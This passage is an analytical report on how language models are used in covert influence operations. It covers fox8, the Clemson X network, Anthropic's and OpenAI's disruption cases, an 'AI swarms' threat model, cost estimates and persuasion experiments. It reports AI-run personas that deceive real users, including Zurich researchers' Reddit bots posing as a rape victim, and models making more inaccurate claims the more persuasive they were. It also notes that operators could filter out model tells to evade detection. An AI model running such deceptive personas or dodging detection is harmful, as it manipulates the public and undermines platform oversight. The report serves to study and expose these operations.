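The scores are less reliable because no person read the replies and the judge was one of the four models under test. The models wrote each reply separately, so the study shows only that a cheap model can stay in character for one message, which is easier than keeping a life story consistent for six months. The models were also poor at following the requested length, and at most a quarter of any model's replies to original posts came within 20% of it.

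### Automated networks on X

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The researchers began by searching for "as an ai language model", a phrase from ChatGPT's standard refusal message, and found 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of these and judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output. Among the rest, they noticed links to the same three suspicious websites. They then collected every account that linked to any of those sites and named the network fox8, after one of the sites.

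The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Many posted selfies stolen from other websites, and most had profile descriptions. The average account had 74 followers and about 150 tweets, of which 26% were original posts, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. The accounts followed and often replied to one another, apparently to make their posts look popular.

Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so they existed long before ChatGPT. The operator may have bought them, taken them over or kept them from an earlier scheme. Paying ten cents to verify a new account would not have provided one this old. The model changed how the network's text was written, but the network's other techniques, such as stolen photographs and mutual following, were old.

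The following year, *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a paper from Clemson University, identified a political network of at least 686 X accounts that had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024, or about 190 times each. Linvill and Warren found no sign that X had suspended any earlier members of the network. If US phone numbers for X accounts cost 8 cents each and half of them work, 686 accounts would cost about $110. A cheap model could write the posts for about $9 at late 2026 prices.

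The accounts only replied to other people's posts. They had an average of 24 followers, mostly fake, but replies under popular posts still get some readers, and a typical reply had several dozen views. The network supported Donald Trump and attacked Democrats. It also backed a candidate in each of two Republican primaries, and both lost. The accounts commented on sport between political replies, probably to look like ordinary users.

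A language model made this approach practical because each reply had to fit a post someone else had just written. The network seems to have started with an OpenAI model. In June 2024 it switched to Dolphin, an open-weight model tuned to refuse fewer requests, and its output rose sharply that month. Either the new model or the start of the presidential debates could explain the rise.

People still matched many of the profile pictures to suitable banner images and presumably chose which races to target. The accounts never answered users who replied to them. Linvill and Warren thought a domestic campaign was the most likely explanation, because the network was too elaborate for a lone enthusiast and its targets were too local for a foreign state. Linvill told Axios that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters in 2024.

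### Personas for paying clients

A business that already has working accounts can spread their cost over several clients. Anthropic described such a business in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). The business used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for at least four political campaigns, apparently on behalf of different clients. Anthropic found signs consistent with state-backed work but did not name a client.

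Besides writing, the system used Claude to decide whether each persona's account should comment on a post, like it, share it or ignore it, given the persona's political position. The system kept each persona's details in structured files so that the same character could continue across many interactions. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though none of their posts went viral. The operator seemed to prefer a steady presence to sudden attention.

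Anthropic could read the requests, so this case is good evidence of how the operator used the model. It is weaker evidence of what happened on the platforms, where Anthropic saw much less. The case also differs from the one in OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), where people asked ChatGPT for posts and ran the fake American accounts themselves.

Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a more ambitious software system that gathers data on individuals, profiles them, and produces messages from realistic personas to suit each profile. The documents also mention profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published an account of the documents in *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act*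 (2025).

The documents refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election, which would be actual use if the descriptions are accurate. The American profiles are only evidence of preparation, and Goldstein and Benson did not report a campaign aimed at Americans. GoLaxy disputed their account and said its products mainly used open data. GoLaxy may also have exaggerated in the documents to impress customers. The documents are much stronger evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to offer than of how many accounts it ran or how well the personas worked.

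### The warning about AI swarms

In January 2026, *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a warning from 22 researchers, including Menczer, who studied fox8, and two members of the Cambridge index team. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, adapt to how people react, and need little human supervision.

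The argument is that agents built on language models might pass for thousands of different citizens over a long period, which the repetitive bots and expensive human staff of older campaigns could not easily do. People judge what is normal partly by how many others seem to believe it independently. A swarm of these agents could fake that independence by posting the same conclusion in different words from each account, and no single post would need to be false or especially persuasive.

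Cost is unlikely to prevent this. If each verification cost 10 cents and half of them worked, 10,000 accounts would cost $2,000. If each account took ten actions a day and read 20,000 tokens before each one, running them all on GPT-6 Luna would cost about $200 a day. Older accounts, followers and network access would add to the bill, but a well-funded client could still afford it.

Green Cicada is probably the closest thing to a swarm that researchers have found. The security company CyberCX (2024) identified at least 5,000 accounts on X that were almost certainly controlled by a single system based on a language model. The system reworded some divisive posts by real users and amplified others. CyberCX judged that it was still experimental. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) reported that the network had returned, with accounts posing as Australians, Americans and Filipinos.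 They thought it very likely originated in China.

Green Cicada fits part of the definition of a swarm because it was large and centrally controlled. Anthropic's case fits another part because a model chose the accounts' actions and the personas persisted. Neither report establishes that the accounts learned from people's reactions and changed the campaign without human direction. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X behaved more like people between 2024 and 2026 instead of flooding the site. Either a move towards swarms or better-trained staff could explain that change.

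Other recent evidence suggests that most fake accounts are much simpler. In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, used AI-generated content to influence the American debate about data centres, according to an automatically written summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026). The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Linvill located at least 59 of the accounts and found that they had no engagement.

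In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network with 10,000 simulated citizens and 1,000 AI operators. A manager agent read progress reports on the campaign and sent the operators private instructions. The researchers compared 13 runs of each campaign with matched runs that had no operators. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. Because these results come from a simulation, they can't settle whether swarms exist.

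These numbers depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. Whenever a simulated citizen saw a relevant post, the program multiplied the post's persuasiveness, as scored by a language model, by the citizen's trust in the source and several other factors, and moved the citizen's opinion by the result. A post that supported the campaign's goal could move opinion towards it or leave it unchanged, but could not backfire, even if it was clumsy. The simulation also had one operator for every ten citizens, a far higher proportion than any known campaign has achieved on a major platform. A larger run with 100,000 citizens and 10,000 operators showed that the software could handle that many agents.

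Olejnik and colleagues say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. Three of them signed the *Science* warning, and the group describes the simulator as a way to study such campaigns "before they are observed at scale on real platforms". In the earlier paper, Olejnik likewise calls the swarm argument a conceptual model without measurements.

Researchers may be missing the best-run networks of fake accounts. Leaked or malformed model output helped them recognise fox8, the Clemson network and Green Cicada, but a more careful operator could filter it out. Investigators would then have to look for coordination between the accounts, which is harder. Very few people responded to the Clemson network or the data-centre accounts, and better filtering would not have changed that.

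## What staffed influence operations use language models for

Some influence operations employ hundreds of people, and some of those people now use language models at work. Much of what outsiders know about how they use them comes from OpenAI, whose investigators can read what a suspected operator typed into ChatGPT and then search social media for the results. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. The company's reports give a rare view of the office work behind a campaign, but they cover only people who used OpenAI's models and got caught.

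### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), defined six categories:

- Category 1: the operation stays in one community on one platform.
- Category 2: it reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
- Category 3: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
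- Category 4: mainstream media repeat its content.
- Category 5: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it.
- Category 6: it leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Researchers can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, because it relies on posts and articles they can check. They do not have to measure whether the targets changed their behaviour, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. The drawback is that ratings depend more on where content went than on how many people saw it. A video with a million views stays in Category 2 if it never leaves one platform, while an article that hardly anyone reads can reach Category 4 if a regional news site publishes it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits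 operations that need to go viral but has limits for others. For example, an operation that harasses a single dissident may succeed without spreading at all.

OpenAI rates its cases on a scale that Nimmo designed, and he is now the principal investigator on its intelligence and investigations team. The ratings can change when outsiders find new evidence. In October 2024 OpenAI put Stop News, apparently the work of a Russian marketing company, in Category 3, largely because several British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add the material without permission. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2.

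### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked it for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who was about to become prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal seems to have delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

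According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user also regularly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The table compares some of the user's claims with the public evidence OpenAI's investigators could find.

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found |
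|---|---|
| The campaign against Takaichi launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" | A small number of posts with this hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025 |
| Operators built a website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same distinctive name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in May 2024 |
| Operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A fake obituary from August 2023, and a Voice of America report from that October about a wave of similar posts |
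| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts that appeared to impersonate the dissident Hui Bo, all created on the same day in December 2024 |
| One province had 300 operators, and other provinces had equivalent teams | No public evidence of the number |
| Teams in the province had experimented with AI models on their own computers | No way to confirm it |
| The user's unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments | No way to confirm the totals, but the posts that OpenAI found had very little engagement |

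The matches are good evidence that the user knew about real campaigns. They don't confirm the figures for staff and output, which matter most for the question of labour. People who write progress reports have a reason to exaggerate their results, but less reason to exaggerate staff numbers, since their superiors presumably know how many people they employ.

Fewer than 150 successes in 50,000 posts is a rate below 0.3%, and some of the 300 shares or comments on a successful post may have come from the operation's own accounts. The Takaichi campaign did even worse. No YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The investigators probably missed some posts, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. At ten cents a verification, with half of them working,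 replacing those accounts would cost about $40, not counting setup time.

The staff also seems very large for the number of posts. If the 300-person team made the 50,000 posts, its members averaged about 167 each on Western platforms. Cyber Front Z, the Russian group, expected each worker to write 200 comments in one shift. OpenAI does not report how long the posts took or how many people the unit had, and the user also described millions of posts on Chinese networks. Even so, writing for foreign readers probably took up a small part of the teams' time.

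Much of the other work was not writing. The user listed more than 100 tactics, some of which involved physical intimidation. A language model could draft a poster or a warning, but officers still had to deliver it. In one case, the user wrote, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online. In another, operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States.

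According to the user, the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing posts and internal paperwork. They mostly ran open-weight models on their own computers. The user named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. Using a model to find critics among thousands of posts could save more hours than using one to write replies, but the reports give no figures for either.

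Nimmo told reporters that the operations were "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI did not give the operations a Breakout rating. Three of the dissident accounts the user described attacking were still active in November 2025, though X had restricted one. The user also claimed that other dissidents had lost followers or stopped posting. If that is true, the operations had an effect that share counts would not measure.

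### Five smaller operations

It is easier to see which tasks people gave the model in the smaller operations in OpenAI's reports. OpenAI chose most of the names in the table.

| Operation | Who ran it | What they used ChatGPT for | Reach | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Five (June 2025) | A marketing company in the Philippines | Reply themes, short comments, sales pitches | Fewer than ten likes, shares or replies per comment | 2 |
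| Trolling Stone (February 2026) | A contractor in Pakistan and Russian-speaking users in several countries | Short articles, translation, comments | Few reactions on Facebook, but some articles on Argentinian news sites | Low 4 |
| No Bell (February 2026) | A user probably in Russia, with a manager | Long articles, social media posts | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers, and articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
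| Data Center Bandwagon (June 2026) | Probably a team at a private Chinese technology company | Comments, images, code, work reports | Little engagement | None given |
| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | Users in Russia | Promotional posts, replies, logos, summaries | Few views for most posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |

The influence operation High Five promoted the Philippine president, Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos, and attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) linked it to the company Comm&Sense. Staff used ChatGPT to analyse political posts and suggest themes for replies, then to write large batches of comments on each theme. The comments were usually ten words or fewer.

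A model saves very little time on a comment of that length. If reading and choosing a generated comment takes half as long as typing one, α in Musser's formula is only 2, and the operator saves time only if more than half of the comments are usable. Posting a comment takes the same time whether a person or a model wrote it. The company still could not dominate the discussions it wanted to flood. It generated several hundred comments for one news report on Facebook that received about 23,000, so its share was perhaps 1% to 3%.

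In another case from June 2025, Sneer Review, a network that probably originated in China, posted a TikTok video with false claims about the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. The operators generated 220 comments, and the video displayed 199, so most of the visible comments were probably theirs. The operators used ChatGPT to write a performance review of the operation, which described in detail how they maintained the accounts, starting with logging in to each one and checking that it worked. OpenAI found that the accounts' behaviour closely matched these procedures.

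The operation Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader, and attacked the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* for its reporting on the case. ChatGPT let people without a common language work on the campaign. Russian-speaking users had it translate articles into Argentinian Spanish, and a Russian speaker used it to translate instructions for the contractor in Pakistan, who wrote prompts in English. The team may also have included Spanish speakers, since some of the activity probably came from Argentina.

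The instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account and a daily progress report. A writer who met Cyber Front Z's quota could have supplied ten such accounts by hand, so posting 20 times a day from an account did not require a language model. Most of the operation's comments appeared under its own articles, where few other people saw them. The operation got its Category 4 rating because regional news sites published some of the articles, and OpenAI could not determine how the operators had placed them there.

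### Articles by people who do not exist

No Bell had more success with long articles than with social media. Many of its articles appeared in African news outlets under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Investigators found no trace of him in Norwegian research databases, and his photograph matched the profile picture of a St Petersburg law student on a Russian legal networking site.

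OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's name. Commissioning them all would have cost about $800 at the $15 that a Chinese content service charged for a somewhat shorter article in the comparison by Williams and colleagues, so the operators saved little even if ChatGPT wrote every one. They probably gained more from fluent English and from not having to hire anyone who might investigate them, as the Internet Research Agency's freelancers had done.

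The operation still needed an editor. The user received edits and detailed feedback in Russian from someone the user described as a manager. The operators also tried to hide signs of machine writing, which left garbled text in an article on one Ghanaian news site. They had to find accounts as well. A Facebook page called Kenya Watchtower had previously been named Farmtown5, which suggests that the operators bought it from a supplier. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from Meta, which banned the pages.

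Other operators have paid to publish their articles. A Chinese campaign called "sponsored discontent" used ChatGPT to produce Spanish-language articles critical of the United States, and some appeared on Latin American news sites as sponsored content, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). Nimmo said this was the first time, as far as OpenAI knew, that a Chinese operation had translated long articles into Spanish and published them in the region. The model replaced a translator, but the operators still had to persuade or pay publishers to run the articles.

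Some operators seem to trust the translations completely. The people behind Stop News used ChatGPT to turn Russian texts into video scripts, translate the scripts into French and write prompts for another company's video generator. The French caption on one video had a grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that software or a person had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it. Videos on the operation's YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no sign that people shared them more widely.

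### Code, paperwork and copied scholarship

The people behind Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for provincial governments in China through a private company. They posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also describes the operators posing as immigrant mothers, students and clerks in the United States to reach Chinese people living abroad.

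Besides comments and cartoons, the operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Automating these tasks could save more labour than generating comments, because each extra account adds logins and checks. They also used it for clerical work, such as pulling usernames out of text and formatting lists for spreadsheets, and for work reports. One of these reports, about Facebook, described plans for lifelike personas, backup accounts and advertising. OpenAI did not say how much of the code worked or how many people the team employed.

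The report covered another Chinese campaign, Tech and Tariffs, whose operators wrote comments and drew cartoons criticising American trade policy. One user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI put this campaign in Category 1. It also linked the campaign to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, although ChatGPT did not appear to have written those posts. OpenAI was both the investigator and one of the targets, and it needs the data centres that the first campaign attacked. Because it had a reason to make the threat look serious, its finding that neither campaign gained much of an audience is more credible.

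OpenAI published these cases five months before the November 2026 US midterms. Both campaigns dealt with American politics, and Tech and Tariffs used cartoons of President Trump, but OpenAI did not describe any attempt to help a candidate or party. In August it exposed the International Burke Institute, which promoted Russian views. The cases OpenAI published in October concerned Latin America and the war between the United States and Iran. Reports from one company cannot establish whether other operators targeted the midterms.

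The International Burke Institute made the least use of generated text. It presented itself as a community of experts in Israel and claimed on its website to work with scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles on the site and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. Some appeared under the wrong names, including a report on migration that carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably.

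The operators probably copied the 36 articles because genuine research looked more convincing and took little effort to steal. They didn't do it to save money, since a model could have written the articles for pennies. DCWeekly's operators also started by copying articles, but they switched to a model when they wanted to change the slant. The institute could leave its copied research neutral and put the propaganda in the index and the country reports.

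Using ChatGPT for promotional posts exposed these operators' whole institute. OpenAI's investigation began with the posts and led to the institute about 18 months after someone registered its website. In Musser's formula, each detection costs the operator a few dollars for a new account, but an operation that has built a credible institution can lose that institution. It therefore has a much stronger reason to use an open-weight model or write the posts by hand.

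### Fake organisations with real employees

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed two operations that it rated higher than most of its earlier cases. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI put a Russian operation called Dark Clark in Category 5 and an Iranian one in Category 4. OpenAI's announcement, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, calls the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines.

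Dark Clark's operators ran the Social Research Center, supposedly a Latin American think tank led by a woman named Mia Clark, who did not exist. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired local people to do research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They did the research in good faith and produced much of what the center published.

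The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI concluded that they controlled the center because they discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire in these reports. They also used AI to make forgeries, including an audio clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

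Johnson attributes the high ratings to such denials, along with fact-checks and mainstream press coverage. A denial shows that officials noticed a false claim and thought others might believe it, but not how many people did. Cheap text can't explain the operation's success, since people wrote most of the center's original material. Cheap audio forgery probably mattered more, as it did for Operation Overload.

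The Iranian operators relied more on the model for writing. They used ChatGPT to edit and pitch articles, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Posing as at least seven invented journalists, they placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Many of the articles drew few comments or shares. OpenAI thought the work resembled that of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client.

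NPR reports that when OpenAI compared the campaigns these operators had described, those that placed stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that used fake social media accounts. No Bell and Trolling Stone fit this pattern. Part of the pattern follows from the Breakout Scale, which automatically gives a higher rating to anything the mainstream media publish. But it also makes sense in terms of cost. A model can write the pitch and polish the article, and an editor who accepts it gives the operation access to the outlet's existing readers for free, whereas a new fake account starts with no audience.

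### What happened to the workforce

The tasks have changed little since the first reports. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described Russian operators who used its models to write comments in five languages, translate and edit articles, and turn news stories into Facebook posts. A Chinese network used them to research social media activity and debug code. In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that the groups it had banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it. It judged that ChatGPT had made work more convenient for another Chinese operation, whose staff used it for research and posts, but had not necessarily given them new abilities.

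People still chose the targets, managed the writers, looked after the accounts, hired local staff and dealt with editors. But an operator can hand some of these decisions to a model too. The persona business that Anthropic exposed in 2025 used Claude to decide which posts each account should like or share.

There are two plausible reasons why operations with large staffs have not obviously shrunk. One is that writing was never most of the work. If a share f of the staff's time goes on writing, and a model reduces the time needed for each post to a fraction t of what it was, the share of total time saved is

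f × (1 − t).

In the earlier example, a handwritten post took six minutes and a usable machine-written one took 1.6 minutes of a reviewer's time, so t is about 0.27. The table applies this value to a team of 300.

| Share of time spent writing | Share of total time saved | Equivalent number of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 22 |
| 30% | 22% | 66 |
| 50% | 37% | 110 |

Nobody outside the Chinese teams knows what share of their spending went to writing posts, but the range of tactics that the user described suggests it was low. A proposed budget from another operation also suggests a low share. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT to work on plans for campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year, and one proposal included local agents and large public events. At $0.40 each, 100,000 posts written by people would have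 cost $40,000, or about 7% of that budget. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the plans.

The other explanation is that models could save a lot of labour but organisations are slow to change. The user in the Chinese case wrote that teams had experimented with local models, but did not say they had reorganised around them. In October 2025 OpenAI also found that people with apparent links to Chinese government bodies seemed to be using ChatGPT as individuals rather than as part of a large official programme. An employee who finishes a report in ten minutes instead of an hour may just do less work that day. The employer saves money only if it notices and gives that person more work or cuts a job, and as Musser pointed out, an office whose standing depends on its size may not want to.

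OpenAI says AI gives operators greater scale, efficiency and fluency, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes*. This fits both explanations, because an operation can use the time it saves to publish more or to report more to its superiors. Translation, drafting and reporting have almost certainly become faster. But faster reports don't increase a campaign's reach, and OpenAI has not published staff numbers for any operation before and after that operation adopted AI.

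The first explanation fits the police teams better, since much of their work happened offline or through private pressure. Slow adaptation better explains operations that consist mainly of posting, such as Trolling Stone, where the contractor still had a daily quota for each account and had to send progress reports. Private contractors should be the first to cut staff or lower their prices, but OpenAI's reports on the Philippine and Pakistani contractors do not include their prices or staff numbers.

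## Whether cheaper text brings more reach or persuasion

An operator who saves time on writing can publish more, but the extra posts only matter if somebody sees them and changes their mind. In the simplest terms,

people persuaded = people who see the message × share of them it persuades.

Most of the evidence covers either reach or persuasion, but not both. Investigators who expose campaigns can count views, but they rarely learn what the readers thought. Experiments can measure whether a text changes people's minds, but because researchers usually pay participants to read it, the results don't show how many people it would reach in practice.

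### Six posts from one prompt

Some of the most useful evidence on reach comes from OpenAI's February 2026 report on Fish Food, its name for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar. OpenAI says the main user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

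All six tweets came from the same model and the same prompt, so neither can explain a 2,600-fold difference in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, which explains most of the difference. The remaining factor of between three and four is the difference in views per follower. The larger account got about one view for every four followers, and the smaller one got one for every 15.

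OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that a model wrote the tweets, which is reasonable, but six posts are too few to confirm it. OpenAI gives exact figures only for the two extremes, and the tweets had different wording. Whoever assigned the tweets to accounts may also have saved the best one for the biggest audience. Other accounts may have helped spread the tweets too. Of the four matching posts that investigators found from another batch on Telegram, two quoted the other two. Nobody posted a human-written tweet from the same accounts, so we can't tell whether a person's text would have done better. A proper test would randomly assign many human and machine texts to accounts of different sizes.

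The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point more generally. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An operator should therefore gain more from reaching more people than from making the text more persuasive.

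An operator without a big account can try to compensate by posting more, which cheap text should make easier. Matching 150,000 views at 57 views a post takes about 2,600 posts. At the prices in the earlier examples, the text would cost 18 cents and the accounts about $26. The pro-Trump network that Clemson researchers found on X took a similar approach, posting more than 130,000 replies to other people's posts. If each reply got 40 views, the network got about 5 million views, and the accounts and text would cost roughly $120 at late 2026 prices.

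That is much cheaper than advertising. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, cite Google prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings of a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip, so 5 million showings would cost between $13,500 and $40,500. Cheap text can therefore gain views, as long as the platform leaves the accounts alone. But a view on X may only mean that someone scrolled past a short reply, whereas a YouTube viewer has to sit through the ad.

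### Reading one article

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda in a survey of 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three articles.

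Each participant read articles on two of the topics. They also rated the claims on the other four without reading anything, which provided a baseline.

| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Any of the 18 GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
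| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, from prompts in better English | 52.7% |

With no human help beyond the prompt, GPT-3's articles had 83% of the original articles' effect. After a person removed the two bad articles, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The last row overstates how well the model would do in practice, because the researchers picked the best articles after seeing how participants responded, while a propagandist would have to guess which ones would work best.

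GPT-3 is long outdated, so these results are mainly of historical interest. They show that text quality had stopped being much of an obstacle before ChatGPT came out, and the later survey of DCWeekly's articles fits this. The original propaganda was easy to match, though, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy. The researchers also asked for opinions right after the reading, on subjects most Americans had probably thought little about, so the 19-point rise is weak evidence of what people would believe a month later.

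### Arguing with a model

A model can also answer a reader's objections, which used to require a paid worker for every conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

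The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, so a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

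Some of the results bear on cost. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so an operator gains little by collecting personal data. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, went from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the researchers had trained the second model on more than 56,000 conversations with known results, and few propagandists have such data.

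The models persuaded mostly by supplying information. Those that made more factual claims changed more minds, but they also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested newer models against people. The models beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. But when the researchers limited a model to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Without the limit, the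 model wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit.

Many influence operations work under a much tighter length limit. The Philippine company behind High Five used comments of ten words or fewer, which are too short for the one advantage the models had over people.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate test of behaviour, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

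Hiding a writer's political bias may matter more for persuasion than hiding that the writer is a machine. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot claim to be human in half of its conversations and found no difference in persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28%. A fake persona could therefore be useful because it makes a propagandist look like a neutral or friendly citizen.

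### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

The participants in these studies knew they were in a survey. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit with 3.8 million users, to see what happened when people didn't know they were being studied. When a reply changes the view of the person who started the discussion, that person awards it a symbol called a delta.

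Ho, in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts but lost 21 within two weeks to shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from other users. One of the remaining 13 accounts posed as a rape victim, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a separate model read the posting history of the people the accounts replied to and guessed their age, race, gender, location and politics. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas.

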